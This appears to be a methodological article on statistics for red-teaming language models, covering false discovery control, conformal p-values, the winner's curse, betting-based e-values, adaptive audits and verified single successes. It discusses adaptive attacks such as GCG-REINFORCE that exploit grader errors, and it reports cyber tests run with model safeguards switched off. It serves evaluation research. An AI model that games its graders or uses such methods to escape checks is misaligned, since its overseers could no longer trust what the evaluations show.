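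The team does need joint exchangeability, because it compares every probe with the whole pool. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 1 percent of failed responses about cell culture and 5 percent of those about network intrusion. The pool is split evenly between the two subjects, and the team runs each prompt once. About 3 percent of the pool passes, so any probe that passes gets a p-value of about 0.03. But a null probe about network intrusion passes 5 percent of the time, so its p-value is too small. Paired controls avoid this problem, because each probe would have a control on the same subject. The team could also build a separate pool for each subject, but every pool would then have to be large.

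Tian and colleagues reject joint exchangeability for their measurements partly because the errors may follow a different distribution in each unit. They add that null samples are often hard to get.

Using one pool for every probe also makes the p-values depend on one another. If the pool happens to contain few high scores, all the p-values will be too small at once. Benjamini–Hochberg still works despite this dependence if the team scores every prompt with the same function and the function doesn't depend on the order of the prompts. Zhao and Sun credit Bates and colleagues (2023) with the proof that these p-values are valid and have the positive dependence that the procedure needs.

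*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger bound of q times the expected share of null hypotheses. If 20 of 200 probes really work, a target of 10 percent gives an FDR of at most 9 percent.

The guarantee for plain Benjamini–Hochberg no longer holds if the team tailors the score to each probe, for example by raising a probe's score when similar probes succeeded. Huo and colleagues allow tailored scores, but for each probe the team must count the findings there would be if that probe's p-value were zero, and use that count to set the probe's limit.

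### The price of a single finding

With n null prompts in the pool, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when none of them scores as high as the probe. For a single finding among 200 probes with q = 0.1, Benjamini–Hochberg requires a p-value of at most 0.1/200 = 0.0005, so the pool must contain at least 1,999 null prompts. If one of those 1,999 matches the probe's score, the p-value rises to 2/2,000 = 0.001 and the team cannot report the finding.

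At ten runs per prompt, the pool would require 19,990 responses, compared with 2,000 for the probes. This may be feasible if a program grades short answers, but probably isn't if an expert has to read each response or if every run is a long scripted task.

The pool of null prompts can be smaller if more probes work. A list of k findings requires n + 1 ≥ m/(qk). With 200 probes, three findings require at least 666 null prompts, and ten require at least 199, which is about the number of controls in a paired design. Only lists shorter than ten need a larger pool than that, and the knockoff filter can't produce such short lists at this target.

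### Decoys and p-values in three audits of a language model

No published study seems to compare these methods on red-team probes. The closest comparison is about patterns in a model's errors. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested JANUS, a procedure that uses decoys to decide which of many apparent error patterns an auditor should report.

The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, the auditor takes the model's error rate on questions with the property and subtracts its error rate on questions without it. In one audit, the model missed 65 percent of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5 percent of those that didn't, a difference of 57.5 percentage points.

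To make a decoy, the auditor picks a property at random and shuffles its yes/no labels among the questions. The number of yes labels and the record of errors stay the same, so any difference in error rates that remains is due to chance. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold t is

(L/K) × D(t) / max(1, R(t)),

where R(t) is the number of real properties whose difference is at least t in either direction, and D(t) is the number of such decoys. The auditor selects properties with the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10 percent.

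This discovery stage uses about half of the questions. The auditor then checks each selected property on the other half, the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if both groups have enough questions and the difference is in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. They wrote 160 questions themselves, each asking for a renewal code in a document with linked tables of staff and projects, and the model answered 102 correctly. It correctly answered 84 of 150 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark where each answer depends on several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. The three audits had 10, 7 and 41 eligible properties.

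JANUS confirmed six properties in the controlled audit and selected none on the two public benchmarks. Five of the six involved long chains of lookups, so they describe a single weakness. In several errors, the model stopped partway along the chain and returned a vendor's key instead of the renewal code. The sixth property was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in their tables.

Repantis and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 to exact permutation p-values and got the same results, including the same six properties. An exact permutation p-value is the share of all possible reassignments of a property's labels that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With q = 0.05, the procedure found only two of the six. Testing each property at 0.05 without correction found four. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 can find more because, with six findings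 among ten properties, its p-value limit is 0.1 × 6/10 = 0.06.

To measure how often the methods report patterns that don't exist, the researchers shuffled the record of errors and reran the analysis 50,000 times for each audit. After shuffling, any association between a property and the errors is due to chance, so every finding is false. The table gives the share of these runs in which each method reported at least one property.

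| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

When every finding is false, the share of replays in which a method selects anything is also its FDR. Benjamini–Hochberg stayed below its 10 percent target in all three audits, while JANUS selected something in 23 percent of the LongBench v2 replays. The holdout check more than halved false reports for both methods.

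Neither method can find small effects with so few questions. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed it in less than 10 percent of cases when the true difference was 15 percentage points. The confirmation rate reached about 80 percent only when the difference was 36 to 37 points for audits the size of the first two, and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2. The null results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern.

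### Why pooled decoys lack the knockoff guarantee

JANUS's estimate of the share of false findings has no added 1, so it is zero when no decoy reaches the threshold, and the auditor reports every property that does. The LongBench v2 audit had 41 properties and 100 decoys. If all 141 differences were exchangeable, the largest would have a 41/141 (29 percent) chance of belonging to a real property, and JANUS would report it. The observed 23 percent is somewhat lower, perhaps because many properties overlap and ties count in favor of the decoys.

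More decoys make this kind of accident rarer. JANUS selected something in 40.4 percent of the replays with 41 decoys, 22.6 percent with 100, 14.1 percent with 200 and 9.8 percent with 1,000.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the scaled number of decoys that reach it is, on average, a correct estimate of the number of false discoveries. But the auditor chooses the threshold after seeing the counts, and the rule tends to select thresholds that few decoys happened to reach. The knockoff proof handles this choice using the symmetry between each original and its own control. JANUS puts its decoys in a common pool without pairing them with originals, so it lacks this symmetry.

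With the missing 1 added, the JANUS estimate would be L(1 + D(t)) / ((K + 1)R(t)). The rule would then select the same properties as a method from earlier in this section, Benjamini–Hochberg applied to conformal p-values, with the decoys as the null pool. A single finding among 41 properties would require at least 409 decoys.

Even this version would need joint exchangeability, which is doubtful here. The auditor shuffles each decoy separately, so the decoys don't overlap the way the real properties do. A property that applies to only a few questions also has a noisier difference than one that applies to half of them. Exact permutation p-values account for each property's group size and need no random decoys, so they are the better choice for yes/no properties of a fixed set of questions. Repantis and colleagues also found no advantage for the decoys.

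### The winner's curse

A separate analysis of the LongBench v2 data, with a different split and 34 eligible properties, shows how much a strong result can shrink on new data. One property had a difference of 36 percentage points in the discovery set, with a p-value of 0.008. That would have been significant if the researchers had tested only this property, but it was not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the holdout set, the difference was 5 points.

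Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The best of many noisy results has probably benefited from luck, so it tends to look worse in a second test. In the running example, suppose an incapable model runs each of 200 probes ten times and the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of the responses. The best probe has a 96 percent chance of passing at least two of its ten runs. A report on that probe alone would then give a success rate of 20 percent or more, at least ten times the true pass rate.

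In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for prompt search, in which developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. In one simulation, all the prompts had the same true accuracy of about 60 percent, and they scored each on 500 questions. The best of three prompts scored 1.5 percentage points too high on average, the best of ten 3.1 points and the best of 50 4.0 points. When one system had 50 prompts and an equally good system had three, the one with 50 appeared better 94 percent of the time.

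An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because it is centered on the inflated score. In another simulation with 50 equally good prompts, 95 percent intervals around the winner's score contained the true accuracy only 49 percent of the time, and the rest lay entirely above it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method, SIREN, that starts after the search ends. The evaluators freeze a shortlist of prompts and randomly split a set of questions that the search didn't use into two halves. They use one half to give each prompt a weight and calculate the weighted average score on the other. They repeat this with several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results. In the simulation with up to 50 equally good prompts, SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

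The researchers also tried the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 open-weight models, two ways of searching for prompts and four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations across the two subjects. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the reported scores and a common reference, the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule.

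| Questions and search method | Score of the best prompt | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These gaps are not all due to luck. At the setting the researchers used, SIREN gives similar weights to all the prompts on the shortlist. If two prompts score 40 and 30 percent, their weights are about 52 and 48 percent. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a prompt that really is the best would beat it even without luck.

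When the researchers compared each method with a target based on its own selection rule, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best prompt and 0.24 for SIREN. But they used the observed scores as the true ones, so the comparison couldn't show how much luck was in those scores. The simulations are clearer evidence of the winner's curse than the benchmark results.

Another drawback of SIREN is that it estimates an average. Most red teams need to know how well their best prompt works, because an attacker would use that one. They can find out by running the prompt again and reporting only the new results.

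### Retesting the survivors

Suppose the team in the running example runs each of its 200 probes once. If the model is incapable, about four pass. The team then runs those four another ten times each. It is now testing four hypotheses instead of 200, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A probe that passes three of its ten new runs is significant (p-value about 0.0009), but one that passes only two is not (p-value 0.016). The team can ignore the 196 probes it dropped, because the luck that selected the four survivors has no influence on the new runs.

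This takes about 240 runs, whereas running every probe ten times would take 2,000. However, it misses more of the probes that seldom work. A probe that passes on 20 percent of its runs has only a 6 percent chance of passing both stages, compared with 12 percent if the team runs every probe ten times and uses the Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests. A probe that passes on 90 percent of its runs has about a 90 percent chance of passing both stages.

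The final claim should rest on the p-values from the new runs. Repantis and colleagues warn that if we use Benjamini–Hochberg on the first results and then drop the probes that do badly in the retest, the FDR of the remaining list may exceed q, because the retest may remove more real findings than false ones. If a list has nine real findings and one false one, and a noisy retest removes six of the real ones, the false share rises from 10 to 25 percent.

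The retest also has to use new data. Repantis and colleagues split the answers from their controlled audit in 200 different ways, and the property of needing a long chain of lookups passed every time. They treat this as a check on how much the result depends on the split, not as a replication, because all 200 splits used the same 160 answers. A team also cannot revise its probes or thresholds after seeing the holdout results and then use the same results as confirmation. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, a new run adds no information, so the team has to vary the prompt or the settings.

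### Errors that repeat on fresh runs

Fresh runs protect against luck, but not against a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a null probe reliably draws a refusal that repeats a harmful phrase, and the grader passes it because of the phrase, as in *Agentic Security*. The probe then passes its first run and all ten runs of the retest. If the team assumes independent errors at a rate of 2 percent, it will calculate a retest p-value of 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, for a false finding.

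A permutation test that compares runs of the probe with runs of a control can fail in the same way. If the probe passes all ten runs and the control passes none, only one of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 results into two groups of ten gives a result this extreme, so the p-value is about 0.000005. But the test assumes that single runs are exchangeable, and that assumption fails here because one flaw in the grader produced all ten passes. The knockoff filter would treat this pair as a single coin flip.

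A pool of null prompts gives some protection. If one null prompt in 200 draws this kind of refusal, a pool of 1,999 will contain about ten of them, all with perfect scores. The probe's conformal p-value is then about 11/2,000 = 0.0055, far above the limit of 0.0005 for a single finding.

The pool helps only if its prompts trigger the error as often as null probes do. If only the strange wording of the probes triggers the refusals, neither the pool nor the retest will reveal the error. The team would then have to read the responses or use a grader without the same flaw.

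## The case for treating a campaign as a sequence of bets

Red teams usually choose each prompt after reading the response to the last one, rather than working through a fixed list, and they stop when they have found enough or run out of time. *CART* (2026) presents a program that automates this process. The program starts with a broad range of probes, follows weaknesses as they appear, and varies its later probes so that they don't just repeat one wording. It found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts did for every model that had such a baseline.

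Ordinary p-values assume that a team fixes its probes and the number of runs before seeing any results. Choosing probes along the way can also break the symmetry that the knockoff filter relies on. Some statisticians therefore propose measuring evidence by how much money someone could have made by betting against the null hypothesis. With this measure, the team can choose each probe and each bet based on all the results so far.

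### The problem with stopping at will

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2 percent of an incapable model's responses. After every probe, the team calculates a p-value, the chance that grader errors alone would produce at least as many passes as it has seen, and stops if the value is 0.05 or less. One pass in the first two probes is enough to stop (p = 0.04), and so are two passes in the first 18 (p = 0.0495). The chance that the team stops within 18 probes is about 8 percent, and it rises with more probes. With no limit on the number of probes, the team is certain to get a significant result eventually.

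Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about it back to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. Despite these warnings, 56 percent of the more than 2,000 psychologists in one anonymous survey admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas and colleagues conclude that researchers need methods that allow such checks.

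### How a bet measures evidence

The null hypothesis in this example is that each probe has at most a 2 percent chance of a false success, whatever happened in earlier probes. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each probe, it splits all its money between a bet that the grader will pass the response and a bet that the grader will fail it. At fair odds for a 2 percent chance, each unit bet on a pass pays 1/0.02 = 50 if the response passes, and each unit bet on a failure pays 1/0.98, or about 1.02, if it fails.

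Suppose the team suspects that its probes pass about 20 percent of the time, so it puts 20 percent of its money on a pass and 80 percent on a failure. A success then multiplies its money by 0.2 × 50 = 10, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8/0.98 = 0.816. If the chance of a false success is exactly 2 percent, the expected factor is

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1,

so the team gains nothing on average. If the chance is lower, it loses money on average.

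Each factor is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if probes pass 20 percent of the time divided by its probability if they pass 2 percent of the time. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proves that every bet of this kind is a likelihood ratio for some alternative hypothesis, even if the person betting didn't have one in mind.

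An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The team's money is an e-process, meaning that it is an e-value whenever the team stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results.

**Ville's inequality** limits how often this kind of betting succeeds by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the team's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short. Suppose the team stops as soon as it has at least 1/α, or at the end of the campaign if that never happens. Its expected money when it stops is at most 1. It has at least 1/α in the campaigns that reach the target and no less than zero in the others, so

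(1/α) × (chance of reaching 1/α) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by α gives the result. The argument works for a campaign of any length, so it covers a team that hasn't planned when to stop.

### Two successes in nine probes

For a 5 percent error rate, the team needs 1/0.05 = 20 units. One success gives it only 10. Two successes give it 100 before any failures. It would still have enough after seven failures, since 100 × 0.816⁷ = 24.2, but an eighth would leave it with 19.7. Two successes are therefore enough if they come within the first nine probes, and three are enough within the first 22.

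If an incapable model produces the four successes in 200 probes that chance predicts, the team ends with 10⁴ × 0.816¹⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ units. Unless the successes come close together near the start, the holding never reaches 20 along the way either. With a false-success chance of exactly 2 percent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is only about 2 percent, because a holding that reaches 20 usually jumps well past it.

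The target of 20 is stricter than a p-value threshold of 0.05, or even 0.01. By a rule of thumb in Vovk (2020), *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, a p-value of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to multiplying one's money by 3.2, and a p-value of 0.01 to multiplying it by 10. The stricter target is part of the trade-off for being able to stop at any time.

A team that ends with 12 units can report that figure, and another team can continue betting from there. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that sequential tests of this kind are formally equivalent to adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers change the sample size or drop a treatment partway through. Medical statisticians have used such designs for more than 30 years. They usually try to use the whole permitted error rate, whereas e-value tests often leave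 some of it unused in exchange for the freedom to continue.

### Choosing the bet

A bad bet can hide real evidence. Suppose 13 of 200 probes pass, when four would be expected from an error rate of 2 percent. A team starting with one unit and betting on a pass rate of 20 percent throughout would end with about 0.0003 units. If it had bet on 5 percent, each success would have multiplied its money by 2.5 and each failure by 0.969, and it would have ended with about 445 units. Losing money is therefore not evidence that the null hypothesis is true, because the team may have bet on the wrong alternative.

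The team can hedge by splitting its money between the two strategies at the start. With half on each, it would end with about 222 units, and this total is a valid e-value because the average of two e-values is also an e-value. The team can also adjust its bets as it learns, as long as it places each one before seeing the result. It should never bet everything on a pass, because a single failure would leave it with nothing to bet.

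A long campaign can build up strong evidence only if the team reinvests its winnings. If the team instead stakes a new unit on a pass in each of 200 probes, four passes return 4 × 50 = 200 units, which only recovers the total stake. *The Language of Betting* uses the same reasoning to explain the Bonferroni correction. A scientist who tries 20 factors and finds one significant at the 5 percent level has spent $20 to win $20. But if the first 19 experiments were each slightly promising, multiplying the scores may give a fairer picture.

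The choice of probes matters as much as the choice of bets. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites work by Hsu and Shekhar in which an evaluator picks the prompts that make the evidence grow fastest. Picking prompts this way doesn't raise the error rate, because under the null hypothesis no probe offers better than fair odds.

### An audit with two null hypotheses

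*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing earlier results. The auditor looks for a failure mode, a group of inputs on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. The group must make up at least a set share of all inputs (5 percent in the paper's experiments).

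The procedure tests two null hypotheses side by side. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the system has a weakness. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within m observations, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor can reject the model's null at any time but can't justify an early pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that any test that limits false passes to a rate of α has at most a chance of α of correctly declaring a pass before the budget runs out. Until the last moment, a strategy that will find a weakness can look exactly like one that never will, so a test that often passed early when there was no weakness to be found would also often pass early when one was about to be found. The auditor therefore starts betting against the auditor's null only at observation m.

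Even then, a pass is little evidence of robustness if the auditor is weak. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, but only if the auditor's strategy is sure to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. They warn against claiming that a system is robust in general when the strategy is poor.

The first test of the method used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The test simulated whether the system answered each question correctly and, in three of four settings, made the system worse at chemistry. The threshold was 85 percent, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. Each setting was run 100 times.

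An auditor who knew the weak spot in advance could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. The adaptive auditor, a program, had to find it by training a small neural network to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It needed more questions than the auditor who knew the weak spot, but did much better than fixed sampling plans designed without knowledge of the weak spot. Those plans often missed the weakness and passed the system. When there was no weakness, no method falsely reported one.

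The second experiment used a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent of the time in its worst category. Eleven categories were weak, meaning that agreement fell below the threshold of 83 percent. Over 40 repetitions, the best adaptive method again detected the problem more often and with fewer samples than all the others except an auditor who knew which categories were weak. It sampled the weak categories more often, although its only inputs were the text of the notes and the category descriptions.

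These results are good evidence that adaptive testing can save effort without producing false alarms. They are weaker evidence about red-team claims, because the experiments treated simulated labels or expert annotations as correct, so no test case could fool the grader. A red team may also care about a capability that appears under one rare prompt, which would be too small a group to count as a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues say that when auditors write their own test cases, as red teams do, the conclusions apply to that kind of case and may not carry over to ordinary use.

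### Several capabilities at once

A red team often tests for several capabilities in one campaign, and it can keep a separate betting account for each. Each account's value is an e-value. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and call the result e-BH. With K capabilities and a target FDR of α, the team sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), and reports the top k capabilities.

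Suppose a team tests five capabilities with a target of 10 percent:

| Rank k | E-value | Required, 5/(0.1k) | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | No |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| 3 | 12 | 16.7 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 12.5 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is 2, so the team reports two capabilities. The first would not have qualified alone.

To prove this, suppose the team reports R capabilities. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false, so that share is at most the sum of αE/K over all capabilities the model lacks. There are at most K of those capabilities, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share, which is the FDR, is at most α.

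This argument doesn't assume independence, so e-BH works however the accounts depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg has no such guarantee for ordinary p-values. To make it valid under every kind of dependence among 200 p-values, a team would have to divide its target false discovery rate by about 5.9.

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that when one decision to stop covers all the accounts, each account must be fair given the results for every capability, not just its own. For example, passes on cell-culture probes might reveal that the grader is temporarily lenient. A 2 percent bound for network-intrusion probes might then be right given only the network results but too low given both sets of results. The guarantee holds if each result depends on the past only through the choice of the current probe.

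The team can also decide which capability to test next as it goes. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that favors hypotheses whose evidence is growing quickly but continues to sample uncertain ones. Under this rule, the team stops testing a hypothesis once it has reported it as a finding, so it never has to withdraw one.

The drawback is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it misses real effects. In the earlier example with 200 probes, ten runs each and three working probes, Benjamini–Hochberg could report all three if each passed three runs, whereas e-BH, with bets on 20 percent, would need each to pass four.

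### Probes that fool the grader

Betting doesn't require controls or exchangeability, but it makes the demanding assumption that a bound on false successes holds for every probe the team might choose. Suppose the grader counts an incapable model's refusal as a success because it repeats a harmful phrase. A team that follows up its successes will then try similar probes, and most of those will be counted as successes too. Four of these false successes in a row multiply the team's money by 10,000.

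Strictly speaking, the team has rejected a false null hypothesis, since its probes do pass more than 2 percent of the time. But they pass because of a flaw in the grader, and the model still can't do the task. The 2 percent limit doesn't hold "whatever came before", because after one such pass, the chance that a similar probe will also pass is much higher than 2 percent.

Adaptive attacks make this more likely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack called GCG-REINFORCE, which adds a string of characters to a request and uses a grader's scores to improve the string. The paper warns that the search may exploit the grader's mistakes instead of getting harmful answers from the model. A person who keeps refining prompts that the grader marks as successful may do the same without noticing.

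Small errors in the bound matter too. If the true false-success rate is 4 percent, each bet at 2 percent odds has an expected factor of 1.18 instead of 1. The chance of reaching 20 units with an incapable model then rises above 10 percent. Paired controls would reflect this error, but the betting record would not reveal it. The assumptions behind the odds are clearly uncertain in red-teaming, which makes it the kind of real example that *There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on testing by betting, asked the method's advocates to provide.

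### Raising the bound

The simplest reply is to set the bound high enough to cover the probes that are most likely to fool the grader. The table shows how many failures a team can afford and still reach 20 units, if it bets on a pass rate of 20 percent:

| Successes | Bound of 2% | Bound of 4% | Bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | Not enough |
| 3 | 19 | 10 | Not enough |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | Not enough |
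| 5 | 41 | 27 | 3 |

If 20 percent of probes really pass, the team would typically need about 10 probes to reach the target with a bound of 2 percent, 17 with a bound of 4 percent and 67 with a bound of 10 percent. With a bound of 20 percent or more, it could not expect to reach the target. A better grader can therefore greatly reduce the number of probes needed. Similarly, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found that in tests of a model's failure rate, using an imperfect automatic grader gave more power than testing directly only if the grader caught most failures and raised few false alarms.

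*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives a general version of this reply. Its tests remain valid even if an adversary who knows all earlier results can change the probabilities of each new result by up to a fixed amount. For pass-or-fail grades, this means adding that amount to the bound. A team that allows 2 percent for ordinary errors and 5 percentage points for unforeseen ones would bet against a bound of 7 percent.

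The adversary can also hide real successes, so the allowance can't be too large. If the original hypotheses are pass rates of 2 and 20 percent, they become indistinguishable once the adversary can move each rate by 9 points. The allowance also applies to each probe separately. Limiting the prompts that fool the grader to 5 percent of all possible prompts is not enough, because a team that finds one may use it repeatedly.

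The odds can also come from controls. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses this approach to audit relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a language model. A dishonest relay may secretly lower the high reasoning effort a customer has paid for. The paper's method, SWAP, sends the same problem at high and low effort in random order. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the auditor can bet on the high-effort answer at even odds.

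An auditor who spreads the money evenly over all possible stakes, from nothing to everything, would have about 32 units after seven wins in a row. In a test with a relay that the researchers controlled, SWAP certified all the honest services and wrongly certified 3.7 percent of the dishonest ones. SWAP needs no bound on the scoring program's error rate, but it needs exchangeability, which it gets by sending two requests that differ only in a setting the dishonest relay ignores. A red team that pairs each probe with a differently worded control has no guarantee of exchangeability.

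## The case that one verified success is enough

The knockoff filter, p-values and bets all weigh a campaign's successes against its failures, which may be unnecessary for a claim about what a model can do. "The model can break into a hardened network" is an existence claim, which is true if there is at least one way to get the model to do it. Someone who has once run a mile in under four minutes was able to do it, however many slower races came before. Likewise, if one probe has certainly succeeded, the claim is true even if a thousand others failed.

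Chouldechova and colleagues criticize how red teams report success rates, but they exempt red-teaming that provides examples of bad behavior without measuring how common it is. They describe this use as a kind of "existence proof".

The knockoff filter cannot support a claim based on one success, because it needs at least 1/q winning probes. P-values and bets can support such a claim if a false success is improbable enough. So whether one verified success is enough depends on what counts as verified, especially on how easily an incapable model could have produced the same success.

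### When the number of tries still matters

Suppose a team makes N tries, and an incapable model has a chance ε of a false success on each. The expected number of false successes is Nε, and the chance of at least one is at most Nε. The table compares three ways of checking for success over 1,000 tries.

| What counts as a success | ε | Expected false successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
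| The right answer to a four-option question | 0.25 | 250 | Almost certain |
| A pass from a grader that wrongly passes 2% of failures | 0.02 | 20 | Almost certain |
| A hidden token that a guess would match once in a million tries | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A hidden token is a random string that the team puts where only a successful intruder should be able to read it. If the model reports the string, it has either broken in or guessed correctly. The team could make 50,000 tries before the chance of a correct guess came close to 5 percent.

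Making more tries weakens the evidence from a success, but one success among many tries can still be strong evidence. Kaur's likelihood ratio of 1/ε, with ε calculated for the whole procedure, is one million for a single try with the hidden token. For a procedure that makes 1,000 tries and reports any success, the ratio is about 1,000, which would still turn odds of 100 to 1 against the capability into 10 to 1 in favor.

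Kaur's formula assumes that a capable model would always produce the success. If it would do so in only 30 percent of campaigns, the ratio is 0.3/ε, which is 300 instead of 1,000 when ε is 0.001. The difference seldom matters when ε is this small.

A team can often make a weak check strong by requiring several correct answers. Someone who guesses on ten four-option questions gets them all right once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. The team has to set the requirement in advance, and the guesses have to be independent.

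### What verification has to rule out

The one-in-a-million figure covers only guessing. An incapable model could also succeed because the token was in a file it could read without breaking in, or because a tester gave away the crucial step in the prompt. If there is a 1 percent chance that the test has a fault of this kind, the chance of a false success over 1,000 tries rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 90.

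More runs won't raise the ratio again, because they would all have the same fault. Correcting for the number of tries doesn't address the fault either. Somebody has to read the record of the run to find out how the model got the token.

Many tasks have no hidden token, and the reliability of other checks varies widely. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 AI systems, each a model with its software tools, on finding undisclosed security flaws in the code of a working product. Each reported flaw is an existence claim about the code. The models first reviewed their own findings and dropped those they judged false. A separate review then checked the rest against the source code and tried to confirm them with working attacks.

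The false-report rate was the share of these remaining findings that the review rejected or could not settle. It ranged from 5.5 percent for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5 percent for Minimax-M3. The odds that a security finding was real were therefore about 17 to 1 for the first model and about 2 to 1 for the second. These rates can't be used as ε because they are shares of the reported findings, not of the failures.

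False-report rates also depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 4.7 percent for ordinary programming bugs and 12.0 percent for security flaws. Muse Glimmer 30B had a higher rate for bugs, at 26.9 percent compared with 20.7 percent for security flaws. A red team that measures its grader's error rate on one kind of task can't assume it will be the same on another.

Stricter checking also removes real successes. Of 1,232 reports that the models explicitly rejected in their own reviews, the later review found that 680 were correct. Many of these duplicated findings that the same model had kept. Excluding duplicates, the models rejected 455 real findings and kept 3,979, so self-review removed about a tenth of the real findings.

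The study also illustrates why failures elsewhere don't refute an existence claim. The review confirmed 265 security flaws, including 38 that every model but one had missed.

### A test network that fell in every completed run

Some claims hardly need a correction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network with no planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use.

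Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Suppose an incapable model had a 10 percent chance of a false success in each run, a deliberately high figure, and that the runs were independent. The chance of 12 false successes in a row would be one in a trillion. Even if the institute had tested a thousand incapable models this way, the chance that any of them would succeed falsely in all 12 runs would be about one in a billion. The only serious doubts are about faults that affected every run. GPT-5.6 Sol is a control for these, because a fault that opened the network to any model would probably have given Sol access too. The control is imperfect, since the institute says Sol might have succeeded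 with more time, more computation or different prompts.

Thesis9 (2026) explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The successes are still real, but they show only that the models can compromise a hardened network from partly inside it, not that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

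A single run would have been enough for the narrower claim. The others are evidence about reliability.

### Why a failed search does not show that a model is safe

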